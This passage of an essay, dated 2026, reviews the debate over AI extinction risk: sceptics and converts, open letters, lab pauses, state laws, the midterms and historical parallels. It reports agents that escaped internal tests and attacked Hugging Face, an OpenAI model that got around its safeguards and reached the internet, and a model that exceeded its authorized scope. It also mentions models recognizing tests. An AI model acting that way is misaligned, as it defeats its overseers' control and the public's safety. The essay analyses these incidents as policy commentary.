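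His claim about design is more convincing as advice on how to build AI than as a reason not to worry. Bengio, who plans to build AI that isn't an agent, also assumes that the right design could remove much of the danger. The two men differ mainly over whether companies will adopt a safe design without being forced to.

### Dangers that people can measure

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, argues that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous evaluation. Her main example is the use of AI to operate nuclear systems, where an unreliable model could cause a catastrophic failure, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, citing WIRED. An engineer who certifies a reactor's software has to say how it could fail and how often. Nobody has done this for human extinction, so regulators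 have nothing specific to inspect.

One reply is that the final catastrophe can't leave evidence before it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that by the time there is concrete proof, it may be too late. But researchers can measure the earlier steps, including how often agents leave their sandboxes, how often models recognize a test and how long a company takes to notice an escape. People who fear extinction have as much reason as Khlaaf to want those figures.

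Her example also narrows the disagreement to one about priorities. A model that launches or disables nuclear equipment by mistake would be a loss of control with perhaps millions of deaths, and people can fear that without believing in superintelligence. Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* argues that apocalyptic fantasies are a useful distraction for people who oppose proven ways of handling disruptive technology. Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction among individual readers.

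### Hype and rules that favour big companies

AI companies could profit from fear in two ways. A product that seems powerful enough to end the world may impress investors, and strict rules that a large company can easily afford may ruin a start-up. According to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, LeCun worries more about the second effect than about extinction. He told TVW that centralized control of AI is the greatest danger because AI will mediate everything people read and hear. Jordan suspects a third motive. He told Cerf that once a company has public shareholders, it can explain every missed target by saying that it was busy saving humanity.

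The philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), thinks the warnings may be partly marketing for some people. She also points out that the people making the decisions aren't the ones who carry most of the risk, as with bankers before the 2008 crash, which is a reason for concern.

Some of the best-known sceptics don't believe the warnings are marketing hype. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people debate whether the warnings are true or dishonest but rarely consider that they might be sincere and wrong. LeCun calls the executives' talk of extinction the worst marketing campaign imaginable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is clever marketing. The hype theory also doesn't explain the warnings from Hinton and Bengio, who have no frontier model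 to sell.

The worry about incumbents is more serious, but it concerns the proposed remedy. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, argues that concentrated power is the greatest risk, and that many competing AI systems could check one another and give defenders better tools. This might work well against criminals, but it's less clear that it would work against agents that cooperate, as those in July did. Even if Naam is right that a few closely controlled laboratories would be a mistake, the danger that led people to propose them could still be real.

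### Who has changed their mind?

Fernando Borretti, who writes about software, explained on 8 September why he went from optimism to extreme concern. *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026) starts with politics. He used to expect new jobs or a comfortable state income, but came to ask why a state would keep paying people who had neither economic nor political power. His argument is close to that of Kulveit and colleagues and does not draw on the summer's attacks.

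The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman used to think that young researchers worried about rogue AI were wasting their talent. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) now contrasts experts who say reasonable things and have been wrong for ten years with experts who say insane things and keep being right. His comparison works against critics who said that AI would stop improving. It is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect models to keep getting better, and it leaves out Good and Vinge, whose predicted dates for superintelligence passed without one. Experts who were right about how capable AI would become could also still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

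The economist Noah Smith told Liron Shapira in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* that he had raised his estimate of the risk tenfold, partly because of AI agents. He had done so by March, so the July attack can't have caused the change.

| Critic or former optimist | Position by autumn 2026 | Moved? |
|---|---|---|
| Borretti | Extremely concerned about power, alignment and control | Yes |
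| Bregman | Urges people to panic | Yes |
| Smith | Much higher estimate of the risk | Yes, but before the summer |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Extinction forecasts are baseless, but catastrophic cyberattacks deserve study | Hardly |
| LeCun | "Zero concerns" about the incidents | No |
| Jordan | Superintelligence is science fiction | No |
| Kaplan | Extinction by AI is a "made-up risk" | No |
| Pinker | Still disputes the alarmed view of intelligence | No |
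| Naam | Concentrated power is the greater danger | No |

Narayanan and Kapoor write that Amodei's warning about agents taking over the whole internet is somewhat exaggerated but not obviously impossible. This is less of a concession than it sounds, because Narayanan says he was already teaching students about such a collapse five years ago. Kapoor also expects AI to give attackers a temporary advantage over the next few years, according to Mediafax.

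Counting the people who have changed their minds is a poor way to judge whether the alarm is justified, because people who slowly become a little less worried usually don't write essays about it, unlike those who change their minds dramatically.

### Where a fear comes from

Kaplan says people fear AI mainly because science fiction has bombarded them with stories about it for years. Arc Digital compares the devotion of people who expect superintelligence to that of religious believers. The scholar Robert Geraci had drawn a similar comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which was mostly about researchers' hopes of leaving their bodies for machines. Shin, in *AI doomsday fears are real, but panic isn't the answer*, repeats the New York Times's point that some people believed in an AI catastrophe long before AI was very advanced.

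Such psychological explanations may be correct, but they count against a fear only if people would have had it whether or not the danger was real. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever anyone makes toast is no evidence of a fire, but there may still be one.

Suppose you think there's a 10% chance that AI is dangerous, and then you learn that a researcher is afraid of it. If she had a 90% chance of being afraid whether or not AI is dangerous, her fear is no evidence and you should stay at 10%. If she had a 90% chance of being afraid when AI is dangerous but only a 30% chance when it isn't, you should move to 25%. An argument about where her fear comes from can at most cancel the evidence that the fear seemed to provide, which leaves you at 10% rather than zero.

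By this test, some of the fear is poor evidence. A person who was certain of doom in 2005 would presumably be certain now whatever had happened since, so we learn little from her certainty. Public concern, which hardly changed after the July attack, is weak evidence too. METR's alarm is stronger evidence, because its own findings surprised it.

The test applies to people's feelings, and their arguments have to be judged separately. Wiener's argument about speed and purpose is no weaker if he got it from a story about a monkey's paw. Mounk raised a stranger possibility with Kaplan, that models may learn how machines are supposed to behave from the science fiction in their training data. If so, the stories would contribute to the danger as well as the fear.

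Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) points out that people have also expected nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming to destroy civilization, which has survived so far. It finds no popular fear of technological doom in the early Industrial Revolution and very little in the late nineteenth century, so it considers this fear specific to modern times. It compares the effect on believers to that of earlier Christian movements that awaited the Last Judgment. But it also says that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

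A long run of false alarms is a fair reason to ask for better evidence. But it is weaker evidence about extinction than about lesser disasters, because no one would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction. Warnings that sound apocalyptic are also sometimes right. Narayanan and Kapoor recall a 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank about a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. Covid-19 spread within months, though it killed fewer people than that. Governments had ignored most of the advice they received after earlier outbreaks.

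### Where calm comes from

Calm about AI can also come from wishes or business interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Véliz says more generally that what we want affects what we forecast. Bengio admits that he ignored the risks for years. LeCun's company is developing an alternative to language models, and Huang's sells chips. None of this shows that the sceptics are wrong, just as films don't show that Scher is wrong, because the origins of a belief don't determine whether it is true.

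A sceptic's calm is evidence of safety only if real danger would have alarmed them. LeCun and Jordan attribute the summer's incidents to bad engineering, and Jordan expects more of them. If they would explain every future escape the same way, almost nothing could alarm them, and their calm is little evidence of safety. Similarly, people who are already alarmed take a model's bad behaviour as a warning, but when it behaves well they may suspect that it has recognized the test. That suspicion is sometimes correct, but someone who always applies it can't learn anything from good behaviour.

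Naam at least says he would change his mind if he came to believe that a model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. But that is nearly the same as the conclusion he rejects, and he would do better to name something people could observe beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to doing this in *AI as Normal Technology*, where they tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. That way, they could be proved wrong while there was still time to act.

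## What has the alarm led people and governments to do?

The alarm has led laboratory staff to petition the government, companies to pause some training, states to pass laws, and some individuals to protest or change careers. Most of these people want to regain control, but of different things. A company that stops training to secure its agents wants control over the system. People who sign open letters mostly want control over development, and someone who rethinks her career because she thinks little time is left is trying to keep some control over her own life. By early December 2026, companies had tightened control over some of their own systems, but American law still did not limit how fast they could improve them.

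### Five public statements

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an uncontroversial open letter calling for more research on making AI reliable and beneficial. Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun both signed it.

FLI's letter of March 2023 was much more demanding. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. In the text, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, they asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and said that unelected technology leaders must not decide this. No leading laboratory stopped. Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company that July.

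In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which was easier because it did not commit them to any specific action.

In October 2025, FLI called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians of the left and right. It described them as the broadest group ever to sign a letter about AI safety. The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign.

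"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), 1,134 people signed it on the first day, including Dario Amodei, and all of them worked at companies building frontier models. By 2 August, the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

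| Statement | Demand | Who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | More research on reliable, beneficial AI | AI researchers, including later sceptics | Musk gave $10 million for such research |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months without training anything stronger than GPT-4 | Bengio, Musk and thousands of others | No leading laboratory paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat extinction as a global priority | Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three laboratories | Governments held a summit on AI safety that November |
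| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until there is scientific agreement and public support | Over 50,000 people from many walks of life | No ban |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible | Over 1,300 employees of AI companies | Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

The people who made the boldest demands had the least power to carry them out. The employees who signed in July could have slowed AI themselves, but they called for neither a stop nor a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace, and left open when anyone should use them. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation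 accelerates* quotes their reason for the request, which is that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, considered the employees' open letter the most important in years, largely because so many insiders were willing to sign. Their support makes the demand harder to dismiss as ignorance of the technology. It also helped their employers say the same thing six weeks later.

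Some people petitioned about livelihoods instead. CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026) summarizes a statement that more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates released on 13 July. They wanted governments and businesses to prepare for an economic change that could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. Slowing AI research would give people more time to prepare, but wouldn't by itself protect anyone's wages.

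### Amodei's essay

In June, Amodei was still asking mainly for political institutions to move faster. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. By September he had decided that AI companies also had to slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI was speeding up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

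1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Banks already work with embedded supervisors.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some such agreements would need government help to be legal.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

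Amodei also explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. He believes an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the danger, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He is probably right about alignment research. But people could have used a pause in 2023 to train evaluators, draft laws and work out how to verify a slowdown, and the lack of these is much of the reason slowing down is so hard today.

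Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Keeping capabilities from the public would do nothing about agents that escape from an internal test, as agents did in July.

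Both companies have begun to let evaluators in. But Zvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators don't see everything an employee would, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic is an example.

### Speed limits and a cap on intelligence

On 30 November both companies went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace for the frontier as a whole. Meanwhile, Anthropic will try its own speed limit. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to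 the Chinese news site ifeng.

A 90-day wait would slow a company far more than a 14-day wait. If a company finishes a frontier model every 75 days, roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and needs each model to build the next, a 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 89 days and cut the number of models it produces a year by about a sixth. A 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to 165 days and cut the number by more than half. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. A 14-day wait would therefore test whether a company can follow such a rule more than it would slow development.

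In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, instead propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if nobody could understand what it was doing. The limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and that OpenAI prefers perplexity as the measure, alongside other tests.

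A speed limit works even if nobody can measure intelligence, but it only postpones the moment when machines surpass their supervisors. A cap would address that moment directly, if someone could measure how close it was. Perplexity alone would be a poor measure because it misses what models gain from later training. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. That is a strong promise, but OpenAI itself would interpret it.

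Some people in the laboratories don't want to keep control in this sense. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentions Axios reporting that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei has rejected the idea and disputed the reporting.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic have each stopped some of their work more than once since July.

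| When | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks, for the training environments |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
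| October | OpenAI | The planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

Safety problems prompted most of these pauses. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the July attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI's September pause came after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted Anthropic's November delay.

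Anthropic seems to be using that delay for safety work. It has moved dozens of engineers off improving its models' abilities and onto safety, monitoring and similar work, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. Amodei says the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue, though, and will make up for some of the lost time.

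These pauses gave companies more control over their own systems but did much less to slow the field. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, so shelving its predecessor delayed the company by weeks rather than years. While Anthropic was announcing its delay, the new head of Google DeepMind credited recursive self-improvement with part of the recent acceleration in Gemini releases, according to ifeng, citing the Financial Times. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

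The laboratories had some warning that they would have to decide whether to pause. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though this is easier to agree with before any laboratory has detected them.

### Washington and the states

President Trump refused to slow AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes his view that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump has also signed orders limiting state regulation. TVW reports that he chose a voluntary arrangement over a mandate, with American intelligence agencies screening frontier models before release.

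On 29 September Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures could well catch a badly secured test. But no court can enforce the accord, and it doesn't give anyone outside the companies a say in how fast they develop AI.

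China responded with suspicion. The Global Times, a state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The charge is partly fair, since Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips while cooperating with it on safety, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thinks the American lead makes it safe to slow down, but a Chinese official could reasonably see the same policy as a request to stay behind. The American and Chinese governments did agree in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, probably because it could help them contain an escaped agent without requiring either side to slow down. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert suggests that restraining the race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear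 treaties of the Cold War.

The binding American rules have come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Colorado's legislature passed a different kind of law in 2024, covering AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

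A reporting deadline only helps once somebody has noticed the incident, which OpenAI was slow to do in July. Companies can also comply with a law only formally. Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and kept another as its real policy. Even so, these laws require companies to disclose failures they might prefer to hide, and the accord has no comparable legal force.

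Congress may still override state laws. Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. The companies that dislike state laws would prefer a federal law that prevents states from going further.

### The November midterms

Two rival funding networks spent heavily to support or oppose candidates over their positions on AI in the midterm elections of 3 November, in which Democrats won control of Congress. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the networks' results.

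| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Prominent backers | Dario Amodei and Anthropic | Marc Andreessen and Greg Brockman |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |
| New York primary | Spent $15 million for Alex Bores, who lost | Spent $8 million against him |

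Leading the Future's higher success rate is misleading because it backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a declared winner. But she counted the two industries together, and one cryptocurrency group spent $166 million, so her figure is weak evidence about AI money. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, point out that both AI networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections.

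It's even harder to say how far AI changed votes. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, but before the summer few had ranked it among their top issues. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in key races, and winning candidates in Texas and Ohio campaigned on it. But Democrats also won in unexpected places for many other reasons. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare similar districts where candidates did and didn't campaign on it.

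The clearest evidence comes from the 43 cities that voted to restrict data centres, because people there voted on the question itself. But voters may oppose a data centre because of noise or their electricity bills. The restrictions give them some control over what companies build near their homes, but a company may train the same model in another town. AI as an issue probably helped some Democrats, but the results don't show that it decided who controls Congress.

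Politicians' fear of voters may matter more than the votes themselves. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, architects of state AI laws, won seats in the House with Public First's help. They can propose a federal law, but passing one will be harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto any that pass.

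### Protests, careers and a picnic

In the autumn, a couple of dozen people met for a Sunday picnic in a San Francisco park to discuss slowing AI. Dony Christie, a community organizer, chose the park because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. He told Marketplace that he hoped people from the two companies might meet there and work out a deal.

The guests disagreed about what kind of control was needed. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches how AI agents work together, called safety an engineering problem and thought better security would help a lot, though she also supported an international slowdown. Elliot Callender wanted to stop advanced AI development completely. He had spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI and was planning actions at the Capitol in Washington. Matthew Khoriaty wanted strict regulation, with companies liable for harm as keepers of dangerous animals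 are.

Some of them had already given up money or changed their plans because of their beliefs. Khoriaty had turned down a job at Amazon that paid nearly $200,000 a year and taken a fellowship at an AI safety nonprofit for about a third of that. Gunasekaran was questioning her plan to do a PhD. Callender said he now crosses the road while cars are still coming, because saving ten seconds is worth a one-in-100-million chance of being hit if he doesn't have long to live. His arithmetic works for anyone who expects to live less than about 32 years, since one 100-millionth of 32 years is roughly ten seconds. But crossing in front of moving cars is presumably more dangerous than he assumes, and if he is wrong about AI, he may lose decades of life.

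These choices are good evidence that the people at the picnic were sincere, but we can't infer much from them about how many others have done the same, because anyone who spends a Sunday discussing an AI slowdown is unusually concerned.

People who work in an AI laboratory have more influence over it than protesters outside. After the Bores primary, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to Brockman's political spending that he backed out of a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. Amodei describes a gentler version of the same pressure. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so for now ignoring their objections can hurt a company.

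### The atomic scientists

Scientists have tried to regain control of their own inventions before. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues from the atomic bomb project petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. Truman probably never saw the petition, and the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later.

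After the war the scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and lobbied Congress against a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy. They largely succeeded, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge. They also wanted international control, but that effort failed. The American plan would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, with the United States giving up its bombs only after inspections were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and tested one of its own in 1949. A committee under Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered work on it to go ahead.

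Alberto compares the position of today's AI executives with that of Oppenheimer facing Truman. The comparison fits the relationship with China rather well, since neither side wants to give up an advantage before it can check on the other. It fits less well within the United States, because the atomic scientists were asking for restraint from the government that owned the weapon they had built, whereas Amodei and Altman run the companies that own the models. They don't need Trump's permission to slow their own work, but they can't make everyone else slow down by themselves.

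### Why biologists could stop

The biologists who halted some of their own experiments in 1974 are a more hopeful example, and Hinton has praised them. They had just learned to join DNA from different organisms and insert it into bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from an animal tumour virus into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

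In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain kinds of experiment, such as giving bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and some required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The American government issued similar guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them as the early fears came to look exaggerated.

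Several things made this possible. The biologists gave up a short list of experiments for a limited time and could carry on with nearly everything else. Most of them depended on public grants, so the funding agencies could later enforce the rules. The biotechnology industry barely existed, so hardly anyone lost a fortune by waiting. The biologists also had a plausible way to contain the danger, which was to weaken the bacteria and test whether they survived.

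The restraint covered only people who worked in the open. In the same years the Soviet Union was building up a secret biological weapons programme, which a letter in a scientific journal could not affect.

AI researchers have few of these advantages. They can't easily list dangerous experiments to postpone, because a single training run may produce a model that both helps chemists and breaks into computers, and nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear. Their employers earn billions from the work. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares eleven days before it announced its delay, so any caution now also costs its new shareholders money. AI researchers also lack a dependable equivalent of a weakened bacterium, because a model can get out of a sandbox, as the agents did in July.

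Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which few companies can afford and which are hard to hide. Inspectors might therefore find it easier to monitor the leading AI developers than every laboratory able to alter a bacterium.

### Slowing down together

Axios describes the laboratories as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. Suppose two laboratories each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 1 each. If a law took 2 points from any laboratory that raced, racing alone would score only 2, and each would do better by slowing down.

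But this may misdescribe what the executives want. If they believe their own warnings, winning the race is worth much less than 4, because the winner also has to live with the machine. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2 from the start. Each laboratory would then prefer to slow down if the other did, and would race only for fear of being left behind. Their main problem would be trust, and embedded evaluators could help by letting each side check what the other is doing. An agreement would still have to include the laboratories that don't share the fear, and perhaps China, where no American evaluator is likely to get an employee's access.
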